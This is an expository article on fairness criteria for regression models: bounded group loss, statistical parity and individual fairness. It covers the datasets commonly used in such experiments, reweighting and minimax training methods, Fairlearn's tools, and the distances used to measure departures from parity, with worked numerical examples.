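# Bounded group loss, statistical parity and individual fairness in regression models

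## Regression models, protected groups and the three fairness criteria

A regression model predicts a number from other facts about a person or place. A university can use one to predict an applicant's first-year grades, and a bank can use one to predict the risk that a borrower will default. Because people act on such predictions, researchers have tried to define precisely when a model is fair, and three criteria recur in their work. Bounded group loss requires that the model's average error on each group, such as each race or sex, stay at or below a chosen level. Statistical parity requires that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar predictions. A change that brings a model closer to meeting one criterion can have no effect on how well it meets another, or can move it further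 away.

### Features, outcomes and loss

A regression problem starts from past examples. Each example has features X, such as a student's admission-test score and family income; an outcome Y, which is the number to predict, such as the student's first-year grade average; and a protected attribute A, which defines the groups to be compared. The model is a function f, and its prediction is f(X).

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Most work on fair regression uses the squared error, (Y − f(X))². If a model predicts a grade average of 3.1 for a student who goes on to earn 2.7, the error is 0.4 and the squared error is 0.16. The mean squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], is the average of this loss over the population. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) describes training as a search through a family of functions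 for the one with the smallest average loss on past examples, often with an added penalty that discourages overfitting. With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the function that minimizes the mean squared error is the conditional mean, which predicts, for each combination of features, the average outcome of the people who have it.

This procedure does not take groups into account. The average loss is a weighted average of the group losses, E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a], with each group's share of the population as its weight. Suppose that 84% of people belong to a group with a loss of 0.10 and the other 16% to a group with a loss of 0.30. The overall loss is 0.132, much closer to the larger group's loss than to the smaller group's. Cutting the larger group's loss by 0.01 also reduces the overall loss about five times as much as the same cut for the smaller group, so training favours the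 larger group whenever lowering one group's loss raises the other's. Del Barrio and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to biased examples will reproduce the bias.

### Distribution functions and quantiles

Statistical parity concerns whole distributions of predictions. A distribution can be described by its cumulative distribution function F, where F(t) is the share of values at or below t. Suppose five students have predicted grade averages of 2.0, 2.4, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6. Three of the five are at or below 2.4, so F(2.4) = 0.6. F(2.9) is also 0.6, because no predictions fall between 2.4 and 2.9, and F(3.0) = 0.8.

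The quantile function Q reverses F, which turns a prediction into a rank, by turning a rank back into a prediction. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) defines Q(u) as the smallest value t for which F(t) is at least u. For the five students, Q(0.5) = 2.4, the median, and Q(0.8) = 3.0. Many methods for statistical parity shift people's scores by applying F and then Q.

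### Scores instead of yes/no decisions

Much of the early work on fairness dealt with classifiers, models that output a yes or a no. A classifier satisfies statistical parity if the same share of people in each group gets a yes. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) explain in *Fair Regression* that this is often not enough, because practitioners tend to resist tools that recommend a decision, which limit their autonomy, and prefer a score they can weigh with other factors. Someone then sets a cut-off or selects the top-ranked candidates, and whoever built the model may not know where the cut-off will be.

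Predictions can satisfy parity at one cut-off and violate it at another. Suppose the predictions are 2.0, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 in one group, and 2.8, 2.9, 3.6 and 3.8 in another. A cut-off of 3.0 admits two people from each group, so parity holds. A cut-off of 3.5 admits nobody from the first group and two people from the second. Parity for scores therefore has to hold at every possible cut-off, which means that the two groups must have the same function F. Agarwal and colleagues note that every yes/no rule made by thresholding the score then satisfies parity too. Some uses need parity only above a threshold. Le Nhat and colleagues study this case, with the example of a hospital that gives intensive monitoring to patients whose predicted risk is high and so cares mainly about high scores.

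Definitions based on error rates are hard to apply to regression for a different reason. A classifier's mistakes are either false positives or false negatives, and each kind can be counted in each group. A regression model's errors vary in size, so if it predicts 3.1 and the actual value is 2.7, a loss function has to define how much the error of 0.4 matters. Equalised odds, another popular definition, requires predictions to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. When outcomes are yes or no, there are plenty of people with each outcome to compare. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) points out that each exact numerical outcome may occur only once in the data, which makes the condition very hard to check.

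### What the criteria compare, and where they came from

Checking bounded group loss requires true outcomes, such as grades or crime counts, because each group's loss is calculated from prediction errors. Statistical parity involves only the predictions and group labels, so an auditor can check it for applicants whose outcomes are never observed. Individual fairness concerns pairs of people, so it requires a measure of how similar two people are, but it doesn't require outcomes or, in its original form, group labels.

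That original form comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), a paper about classification. In one of its examples, an advertising network sorts website visitors into categories that determine which credit card offers they see. The paper's classifiers are randomised, so they assign each person a set of probabilities over outcomes. To be fair, a classifier must ensure that two people's probabilities differ by no more than the distance between the two people. Dwork and colleagues gave no general method for choosing that distance. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they called justifying its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They also judged statistical parity, a form of group fairness, inadequate by itself because it can hold while some individuals get a plainly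 unfair result.

Berk and colleagues applied the distinction between group and individual fairness to linear and logistic regression by adding a fairness penalty with an adjustable weight to the training loss. Their group penalty lets differences in predictions in one direction cancel differences in the other. Their individual penalty applies to each pair of people, one from each group, who have similar outcomes but different predictions. Because it treats people as similar when their true outcomes are close, it doesn't need a separate similarity measure, but it does need those outcomes. Bounded group loss is therefore the only one of the three criteria that needs outcomes if individual fairness is defined as Dwork and colleagues defined it, but not under every later variant.

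Two years later Agarwal and colleagues used statistical parity and bounded group loss, both of which they credit to earlier literature, as constraints. They minimise the average loss while limiting either the departure from parity or each group's loss. Their algorithms work for many kinds of model and loss. Their square loss includes a factor of one half, so a limit of 0.05 corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.10. They do not include individual fairness as a constraint, and none of these three papers studies it together with bounded group loss. Of the three possible pairings of the criteria, this is still the least familiar.

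### Group-aware and group-blind models

A group-aware model takes the protected attribute A as an input when it predicts, so its predictions have the form f(X, A). A group-blind model predicts with f(X), although it may have used A during training. In what Berk and colleagues call the single-model setting, for example, the formula omits A, but the training procedure uses it to compute the fairness penalty. Their separate-models setting, with one formula per group, is group-aware.

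Leaving A out does not by itself produce statistical parity, because other features can carry much the same information. A person's neighbourhood may largely reveal their race, for instance. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that guessing each person's group from X and then applying the correction a group-aware model would have used generally fails. In the paper's illustration, this leaves the gap between the groups' predictions in place. Building on earlier work by Divol and Gaucher, the paper also describes the most accurate group-blind model under parity. That model's prediction depends on the conditional mean outcome and on a measure of how strongly the person's features point to one group rather than the other, so it still uses information about group membership even though it is not given A.

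Group-aware models can give two people with identical features different predictions purely because of their group. Del Barrio and colleagues note that basing a decision even partly on the protected attribute amounts to disparate treatment, a doctrine of US anti-discrimination law. Using the attribute may also help less than expected. Across six datasets, Berk and colleagues found that separate models for each group barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, apparently because they overfit more easily. They tested linear and logistic models, so the result may not extend to more flexible ones.

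### The Law School and Communities and Crime datasets

Experiments on fair regression often use the same two datasets. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) uses both, along with a smaller one on insurance costs, because earlier studies used them frequently. Generali Lince and colleagues also tested their method on both datasets in 2026.

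The Law School dataset comes from a Law School Admission Council study of students who entered US law schools in the fall of 1991. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), it covers 163 of the 172 accredited schools and about 23,000 of roughly 40,000 entrants. The usual regression target is a grade average, and the usual protected attribute is race. In the version described in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 84% of the 20,798 students are white, and the other 3,307 are combined into a single non-white group. The bar exam pass rate is 92.1% for the white students and 72.3% for the others. The data are over thirty years old and include nobody who failed to get into law school, which is a limitation for a model meant to help choose among applicants.

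There is also no single Law School dataset. The versions in *FairReweighing* (2025), *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) and *FairlyUncertain* (2024) differ from one another and from the older ones:

| Source | Students | Target | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and colleagues | 27,478 | passing the bar exam (yes/no) | gender |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 20,649 | grade average | race, white or non-white |
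| *FairlyUncertain* | 22,342 | law school grade average | race |
| *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* | 22,407 | undergraduate grade average | race, Black or White |
| *FairReweighing* | 22,407 | first-year law school grade average | race or gender |

Losses from different rows of this table cannot be compared. Some of the tasks are also odd. For example, the version that predicts undergraduate grades uses bar passage as a feature, even though the students took the bar exam years after college.

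The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) describes 1,994 US communities rather than individual people, with 122 predictive features from the 1990 census and a 1990 survey of police departments. The target is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents, from 1995 FBI data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its distribution is skewed, with a median of 0.15 and a mean of 0.24. The rescaling sets every value more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1.00, so the target doesn't distinguish among the most violent communities. Most of the police columns are empty for 1,675 communities. The compilers also left out cities, many of them in the Midwest, where disputes over how to count rapes had made the crime figures unreliable.

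Race is the protected attribute, but communities are racially mixed, and researchers use different cutoffs to group them. Agarwal and colleagues split the communities by whether the majority of residents is white. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* reports a common alternative, a cutoff of 0.06 on the rescaled share of Black residents. This is the median of the column, so the two groups are similar in size, and a community can count as "black" when only about 6% of its residents are Black, or even fewer.

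Berk and colleagues describe a third split, based on whether a community has a higher percentage of Black residents than of any other group. The columns they list for this comparison include "blackPerCap" and "whitePerCap". The UCI Machine Learning Repository documents those two columns as per capita incomes and warns that comparing them within a community is not meaningful. If the code followed the description, the groups in that experiment do not reflect the communities' racial make-up.

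Crime and race are closely linked in these data, wherever the line between groups is drawn: the correlation between the target and the share of Black residents is 0.63. Predictions that track the target will therefore tend to differ between the groups, which makes statistical parity a demanding requirement. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the dataset to a project to build software for police departments and lists nine fair-regression papers that use it. *FairlyUncertain* keeps the dataset to allow comparison with prior work, but notes "significant concerns with automating criminal justice".

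## Bounded group loss and how a model is trained to meet it

A model f satisfies bounded group loss at level ζ if

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where ℓ is the loss function. With squared error, the square root of ζ is easier to interpret than ζ itself. For example, a limit of 0.25 on predictions of a grade average allows each group a root mean squared error of half a grade point. Agarwal and colleagues explain that in speech or face recognition such a limit means that every group gets good service, while in lending or hiring it prevents a model from being very inaccurate for some groups. They also let the user set a separate limit ζₐ for each group, which becomes important when some groups' outcomes are harder to predict.

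The criterion limits the size of the errors but not their direction. If a model predicts 0.3 too high for every man and 0.3 too low for every woman, both groups have a loss of 0.09, and the model passes at any ζ of 0.09 or more.

### Estimating group losses from test data

An auditor estimates a group's loss by averaging its members' squared errors on a test set held out from training. The standard error is about s/√n, where n is the number of group members in the test set and s is the standard deviation of their squared errors. Suppose the limit ζ is 0.25, the estimated loss is 0.24 and s is 0.30. With 100 group members, the standard error is 0.03 and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.30, so the group's true loss could plausibly be above or below the limit. With 10,000, the interval runs from 0.234 to 0.246, which is entirely below the limit.

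In a small group, a few very large errors can dominate the average and make this simple interval unreliable. An alternative is the bootstrap, which recomputes the loss on many random resamples of the test set. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that began at Microsoft Research, computes metrics by group with its MetricFrame class. The release notes for v0.12.0 include a fix to its bootstrapping.

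Checking many groups adds to the uncertainty. With eight separate groups and a 95% interval for each, there is about a one in three chance that at least one interval doesn't contain the true loss. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all eight do needs wider intervals.

### An example with one constant

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the population and all its members have an outcome of 0, while group B makes up the other 20% and all its members have an outcome of 1. The model has no features, so it predicts the same constant c for everyone. Group A's loss is then c², and group B's is (1 − c)².

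Ordinary training minimises the average loss, 0.8c² + 0.2(1 − c)². The minimum is at c = 0.2, the population mean, where group A has a loss of 0.04 and group B a loss of 0.64. If each group's loss can be at most ζ = 0.25, the only acceptable constant is c = 0.5, because group B's loss is over the limit when c is lower and group A's is over it when c is higher. With any lower ζ, no constant is acceptable.

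A Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer and also works for larger models. This method adds the term λ[(1 − c)² − ζ] to the average loss, where λ ≥ 0 penalises group B's loss. The minimum moves to c = (0.2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which equals 0.5 when λ = 0.6. This is equivalent to ordinary training with each member of group B counted 1 + 0.6/0.2 = 4 times, which gives group B's 20% of the population as much total weight as group A's 80%.

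| Limit ζ | c | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average loss | Multiplier on B | Weight per member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or more | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 4 |
| below 0.25 | none | | | | | |

Lowering ζ by a small amount raises the average loss by about that amount times the multiplier λ, and each further cut in group B's loss raises the average loss by more than the one before.

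The model in this example cannot meet a limit below 0.25 because it is too simple, not because the outcomes are unpredictable. With one feature that distinguished the groups, it could predict 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and both losses would be zero. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the criterion as a diagnostic. If a group's loss cannot be brought below ζ, they recommend that the developer collect more data for that group or develop features that are more informative about its members. In this example, a new feature would help but more data would not.

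### Training by repeated reweighting

With many features and several groups, there is usually no simple formula for the multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues search for them with an algorithm based on the Lagrangian

L(f, λ) = average loss of f + Σₐ λₐ (loss of f on group a − ζₐ),

which has one multiplier for each group. They treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a model to make L as small as possible, and the other chooses multipliers to make it as large as possible, subject to a cap M on their sum. The algorithm works as follows:

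1. Give every group a score θₐ of zero.
2. Convert the scores into multipliers, with λₐ = M·exp(θₐ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where the sum runs over all groups.
3. Fit an ordinary regression in which each member of group a has a weight of 1 + λₐ/pₐ, where pₐ is the group's share of the training data.
4. Average the models and the multipliers from all rounds so far. Stop if neither player could improve their result by more than a small tolerance by changing their own choice.
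5. Otherwise, add η × (the latest model's loss on group a − ζₐ) to each score, where η is a step size, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is an exponentiated-gradient update. Because the multipliers depend on the exponentials of the scores, a group whose loss is over its limit gains weight relative to one whose loss is under. The one-constant example with ζ = 0.25 can be run with a cap of 3 and a step size of 1. This step size is much larger than the theoretical value, but it makes the changes easy to see. Both multipliers start at 1, and the first regression gives c = 0.40. Group B's loss is then 0.11 over its limit and group A's is 0.09 under, so group B's multiplier rises to 1.11 and group A's falls to 0.90. The next two regressions give c = 0.43 and c = 0.46, approaching 0.5.

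Step 3 requires only a regression method that accepts weights, so the algorithm works with many kinds of model. The output is a randomised mixture of all the fitted models. Each prediction comes from one of these models, chosen at random, so the same person can get different predictions on different occasions.

With squared error, a simple way to avoid this randomness is to average the models' predictions. Squared error is convex, so the average's loss in every group is no higher than the mixture's, and the average meets the limits whenever the mixture does. Averaging linear models gives another linear model, but averaging single decision trees generally gives a larger model than any of the originals.

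Some limits are impossible to meet, so the algorithm ends by checking each group's loss. If any group's loss exceeds its limit by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm returns "null" instead of a model.

### The guarantee and its limits

Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with high probability. If the algorithm returns a mixture, its average loss is only slightly higher than that of the best mixture meeting the limits, and its group losses are at most slightly above those limits. If the algorithm returns "null", no mixture of models from the chosen class can meet the limits. A returned mixture does not prove that the exact limits are achievable, because its group losses may be slightly over them.

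The excess is proportional to n^(−ω) for the average loss and to nₐ^(−ω) for group a's loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training examples, nₐ is the number from group a, and ω is at most 1/2 and depends on how flexible the models are. When ω is 1/2, halving the excess takes about four times as much data. The proof also assumes that the user loosens each group's limit during training to allow for sampling error, by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

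This guarantee is of little practical use for small groups. With two groups, 95% confidence and ω = 1/2, the theorem requires loosening each limit by more than 5.1/√nₐ. For a group of 100 people, that is more than 0.51. The largest possible loss is only 0.5 under the paper's halved squared error with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, so the loosened limit rules out no model. For a group of 10,000 people, the limit must still be loosened by more than 0.05, or 0.10 in mean squared error.

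Worst-case bounds like these are often much more pessimistic than typical results, but the 2019 paper gives no evidence of how the algorithm performs in practice. All of its experiments test its separate algorithm for statistical parity.

### Choosing ζ, and the worst group's loss

Only some values of ζ are useful. A limit above the highest group loss of the ordinarily trained model changes nothing, and no model can meet a limit that is too low. In the one-constant example, the useful range is from 0.25 to 0.64. A developer can try several values in this range and plot the average loss against the worst group's loss. Agarwal and colleagues intend their algorithms for exploring such trade-offs and advise investigating any large one, since it may point to a problem with the data. The limit can also be based on the model's intended use. If an adviser cannot use grade predictions with a typical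 error above half a point, ζ should be 0.25, whatever the ordinary model achieves.

The lowest achievable ζ equals the lowest worst-group loss that any model in the class can reach. Some researchers aim for this value by training the model to minimise the worst group's loss, an approach known as minimax or min-max fairness. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M2FGB*, connect it to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. They also point out that once the worst group's loss is as low as the data allow, improving the model for other groups does not improve the objective. Bounded group loss avoids this problem because it selects the model with the lowest average loss among those that meet the limits.

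Both approaches differ from accuracy parity, which requires equal group losses. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.10 and 0.30, and no available model can do better than 0.30 for the second group. The model already meets bounded group loss at ζ = 0.30. To achieve accuracy parity, the developer would have to worsen predictions for the first group until its loss was at least 0.30. Pereira and colleagues show that this kind of harm makes a model look fairer when unfairness is measured by the gap between the highest and lowest losses, since raising the lowest loss narrows the gap without helping anyone.

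They also present a short proof by Martinez and colleagues that a minimax model is at least as accurate for every group as any model with equal losses. Suppose an equal-loss model had a lower loss than the minimax model for some group. Its loss is the same in every group, so its worst-group loss would also be lower than the minimax model's. This is impossible because the minimax model has the lowest worst-group loss of any model.

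A small ζ does not always make the groups' losses similar, although Fairlearn's user guide *Mitigation* says that with a reasonably small ζ "the losses of all groups are very similar". In the one-constant example, both losses are 0.25 at the lowest achievable limit. But when the losses are 0.10 and 0.30 at the lowest achievable limit, one is still three times the other.

### When one group's outcomes are noisier

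With squared error, a group's loss is the sum of two parts. The first is noise, the variation in outcomes among people with identical features. The second is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the group's conditional mean. No model can reduce the noise without better features. A single limit for all groups must therefore be at least as high as the noise in the noisiest group, and it may be too loose to protect the other groups. If the model is instead trained to minimise the worst group's loss, the noisiest group can largely determine the model.

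If outcomes in group B of the one-constant example instead vary around 1 with a variance of 0.6, group B's loss becomes (1 − c)² + 0.6. The constant that minimises the worst group's loss then moves from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises group A's loss from 0.25 to 0.64. Yet the best constant for group B is still 1, and the noise adds 0.6 to its loss whatever the value of c.

One response is to compare regrets. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve for that group alone. Both terms include the noise, so it cancels. In the changed example the regrets are c² and (1 − c)², and minimising the larger one gives c = 0.5 again.

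Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that regret can also mislead, because a given reduction in loss may be most of what is possible for one group and very little of what is possible for another. They start from a simple baseline model, such as one that predicts the mean for everyone, and define a group's relative improvement as

(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − best achievable loss for the group).

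A relative improvement of 0% means that the model is no better than the baseline for that group, and 100% means that it is as good as a model trained for that group alone. Han and colleagues choose the model whose lowest relative improvement across groups is as high as possible. If the baseline belongs to the model class, the chosen model is never worse than the baseline for any group, because the baseline scores 0% for every group and the best lowest score therefore cannot be negative.

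Their main example uses 2018 US census survey data to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age. Compared with the baseline, a model could reduce the loss for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. Minimising the larger regret gave a relative improvement of 82% for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose loss was higher than under the baseline. The method of Han and colleagues gave both groups a relative improvement of 57%.

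Large differences of this sort were common in their data. They ran 400 comparisons, covering the 50 states, two groupings (race and sex) and four features. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

Percentages can make this change look more even than it is. If the possible reduction in loss is 100 units for non-white workers, it is about 10 for white workers. On that scale, moving from the minimax-regret model to the relative-improvement model lowers the white group's average loss by about 13 units and raises the non-white group's by 25.

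The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. In the one-constant example, suppose the baseline is the population mean, 0.2. Any other constant raises one group's loss, so relative improvement selects 0.2, as ordinary training does, and group B's loss stays at 0.64. Han and colleagues do not claim that relative improvement is best in every setting. They recommend that users first decide which properties they need, such as results that do not depend on the scale of each group's loss.

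The 2019 algorithm can handle both alternatives because it allows a separate loss limit, ζₐ, for each group. To bound regret, a developer sets ζₐ to the group's best achievable loss plus a common allowance. To guarantee a relative improvement of at least ρ, the developer sets ζₐ to the baseline loss minus ρ times the group's largest possible reduction. Both require estimating each group's best achievable loss, which is hardest for small groups.

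The plain loss is also worth tracking, because noise depends on the features that the developer has collected. If those features are weak predictors for one group, even the best model for that group will have a high loss, though its regret can be close to zero. An absolute limit on loss exposes this problem, which a limit on regret can hide.

### Boosted trees and limited data

The earlier minimax algorithms of Martinez and colleagues and of Diana and colleagues refit an entire model in each round, which is slow on large datasets. Pereira and colleagues designed a faster method for gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time. Their objective is a weighted average of the overall loss and the worst group's loss. Before adding each tree, the method raises the weights of groups with high losses and lowers the weights of the others, so a single training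 run fits both the model and the group weights. In their classification experiments, this took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary boosting, compared with 12 to 42 times for the algorithm of Diana and colleagues.

Their regression experiment was less encouraging about the fairness objective. They used a sample of 50,000 students from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, formed eight groups by race and gender, and predicted each student's share of correct answers. Their method reached the best combination of overall and worst-group loss of the three methods compared. But when they chose model settings that put more emphasis on the worst group's loss in the validation data, that loss got worse in the test data. They suggest that the models may have failed to generalise to a small subgroup. Giving a small group more weight makes the model fit that group's training examples more closely, including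 patterns that may be due to chance. A developer therefore needs to check that the model meets every limit on data not used for training or for choosing settings.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyse how limited data affects linear regression with two groups. In their setting, a designer chooses a weight for each group's loss and fits one model to a finite sample. They find that sampling error can raise one group's loss while lowering the other's, even when it barely changes the weighted average. The fitted model can therefore balance the two groups' losses differently from what the designer chose. This difference shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of each group's sample size.

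These results can also guide data collection when a group's loss is too high. If features predict outcomes in much the same way in both groups, Fallah and colleagues advise taking more examples from a group with a larger weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If features predict outcomes very differently in the two groups and the designer does not know how the features are distributed, they advise collecting similar numbers of examples from each group.

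### What Fairlearn offers

Fairlearn still supports bounded group loss. Its *Frequently asked questions*, which lists version 0.14.0 from June 2026, names two training methods that accept the constraint. ExponentiatedGradient is the library's version of the repeated-reweighting algorithm. GridSearch instead tries a range of multipliers. The notebook *demo grid search reduction regression sklearn.ipynb*, which shows how another fairness toolkit uses GridSearch, explains that the method returns a single, non-random model, the most accurate of the candidates that meet the limit.

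In the Fairlearn class BoundedGroupLoss, the user chooses a loss function and sets ζ with the upper_bound argument. Fairlearn's squared loss omits the 2019 paper's factor of one half and clips values to a range that the user specifies. In an example from the Fairlearn guide, a prediction of 1.3 for an outcome of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.16, but clipping the prediction to 1 reduces the error to 0.01. If the deployed model does not clip its predictions the same way, its group losses can be higher than the ones used in training.

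By default, Fairlearn runs ExponentiatedGradient for at most 50 rounds. The predictions are randomized, but the fitted object stores the individual models and their probabilities, so with squared error a user can compute the weighted average prediction instead. The documentation does not mention a "null" result for limits that no model can meet, so users should compare each group's loss with ζ after training. The gamma function reports these losses without subtracting ζ, so a positive value does not by itself mean that a group exceeds the limit.

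## How statistical parity is defined and measured for continuous predictions

A model f satisfies statistical parity if its prediction f(X) is statistically independent of the protected attribute A:

P(f(X) ∈ S | A = a) = P(f(X) ∈ S) for every group a and every set S of possible predictions.

In other words, learning someone's prediction gives no clue to their group. For a group-aware model, f(X, A) takes the place of f(X).

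Nobody could check every set S, but cut-offs are enough. Agarwal and colleagues work with the equivalent condition

P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every cut-off z.

Independence implies this condition because "all predictions of z or more" is one of the sets S. The converse also holds. The share of a group with predictions of at least 3 but below 5 is the share at or above 3 minus the share at or above 5. So if the groups' shares match at every cut-off, they also match on every interval, and the shares on all intervals determine the whole distribution.

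In *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019), Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues call this condition strong demographic parity because it is stricter than parity of yes/no decisions at one cut-off. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) contrasts it with a weak version that requires only equal average predictions. An insurer can meet the weak version while giving one group most of the low premiums and most of the high ones, as long as the groups' averages are equal.

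### Measuring the departure from parity

Real predictions rarely satisfy parity exactly, so researchers measure how far they are from it. Let F and Q be the distribution and quantile functions of the predictions in each of two groups, a and b. The main measures are:

- Mean gap: |E[f(X) | A = a] − E[f(X) | A = b]|
- Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance: the maximum over t of |F_a(t) − F_b(t)|
- Wasserstein distance W₁: ∫ |F_a(t) − F_b(t)| dt, which equals ∫₀¹ |Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)| du
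- Wasserstein distance W₂: the square root of ∫₀¹ (Q_a(u) − Q_b(u))² du

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the groups' selection rates at any cut-off. W₁ is the area between the two distribution functions, and Jiang and colleagues prove that for scores between 0 and 1 it equals the average difference in selection rates over all cut-offs. The quantile formulas also let us interpret these distances by comparing the predictions of people with the same rank in each group, ordered from lowest to highest prediction. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) explain in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* that W₁ is the average gap across ranks and W₂ is the root-mean-square gap. They also study W∞, the largest gap at any rank.

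Suppose a model predicts 4 and 6 for the two members of one group, and 2 and 8 for the two members of another. Both groups have a mean prediction of 5, so the mean gap is 0. Half of the second group and none of the first have predictions at or below 3. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is one half. Matching the predictions by rank pairs 4 with 2 and 6 with 8. Each pair differs by 2, so the Wasserstein distances W₁ and W₂ are both 2. A rule that selects everyone with a prediction above 5 selects one person from each group, but raising the cut-off to 7 selects only from the second group.

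The mean gap misses all of this because the groups differ only in spread. Their standard deviations are 1 and 3, and that difference accounts for the entire W₂ of 2. The other measures have blind spots too, as three cases on a scale from 0 to 10 show:

| Predictions in the two groups | Mean gap | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | W₁ | W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6; 2 and 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| everyone 5.00; everyone 5.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
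| everyone 2; 99% at 2 and 1% at 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does not measure how far apart the predictions are. It reaches its maximum in the second row, where the difference is trivial unless a cut-off falls between 5.00 and 5.01. In the third row it is tiny, although one person in a hundred gets a prediction 8 points higher. W₂ is the most sensitive to that case because it squares the gaps. W₁ is an average, so it can be small even when selection rates differ completely at one cut-off.

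That last problem arises only when predictions are bunched closely together. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) links the two distances for continuous distributions. If one group's density never exceeds a constant C, the gap between the distribution functions can close only gradually on one side of its peak, so W₁ is at least the squared Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance divided by 2C. A small W₁ then guarantees similar selection rates at every threshold.

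The Wasserstein distances W₁ and W₂ also depend on the units of the prediction. Dividing every prediction by 10 divides them by 10 but leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance unchanged. Wasserstein distances are therefore easy to interpret when the predicted value itself has consequences, such as a premium in dollars, but a distance of 0.1 in grade points cannot be compared with 0.1 on a rescaled crime rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the natural choice if people will apply an unknown cut-off to the scores. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) also treats the choice of distance as dependent on the problem.

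Relying on the mean gap alone can make a model look much fairer than it is. In an example from *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), one group has four predictions of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and everyone in the other group has a prediction of 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.45 selects the whole second group and one in five of the first.

They found the same pattern in neural networks that use US census survey data to estimate the probability that a person is employed. A penalty during training cut the mean gap between men and women by 94%, from 6.73 to 0.39 percentage points, but cut the area between the distribution functions by only 54%, from 7.12 to 3.30. The penalty lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points, so parity appeared to require almost no loss of accuracy when measured by the mean gap. Another training method reduced the area to 0.97, but lowered average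 accuracy from 81.8% to 77.7%.

### Comparing each group with the whole population

The 2019 constraint of Agarwal and colleagues compares each group's distribution with that of the whole population, and limits the largest difference for group a to a chosen slack εₐ. This is also a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, but it gives smaller numbers than a comparison between groups, because the population includes the group itself. With two groups, the difference between group a and the population is

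F_a(t) − F(t) = (1 − pₐ)(F_a(t) − F_b(t)),

where pₐ is group a's share of the population. For two equal groups this halves the distance, so the predictions 4 and 6 versus 2 and 8 score 0.25 instead of 0.5. A slack of 0.1 would allow selection rates in the two groups to differ by up to 0.2.

When the groups differ in size, the smaller one is further from the population. In the Law School data, where 84% of students are white, a distance of 0.5 between the groups would put white students 0.08 from the population and the other students 0.42 from it. If both groups have the same slack, only the smaller group's limit matters. Papers that report "the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance" may compare the groups with each other or with the population, so their numbers can differ by a factor of two for the same model.

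Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, define parity as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of zero between the prediction distributions of every pair of groups. The two definitions differ only when a model is allowed some departure from parity.

### Estimates from samples

An auditor replaces each distribution function with the share of sampled people at or below t. For two groups with n₀ and n₁ members, *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) computes the largest value over t of

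|(number in group 0 at or below t)/n₀ − (number in group 1 at or below t)/n₁|.

Measuring statistical parity doesn't require outcomes, so the sample can include everyone the model has scored. The estimated distance between the groups' prediction distributions is almost never zero, even under exact parity, because two random samples from the same distribution differ by chance. With continuous predictions, exact parity and 100 people in each group, the estimate averages about 0.12 and exceeds 0.19 one time in twenty. With 10,000 in each group, these values fall to about 0.012 and 0.019. When the groups differ greatly in size, the error depends mostly on the size of the smaller one. With 100 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, the estimate still exceeds about 0.14 one time in twenty.

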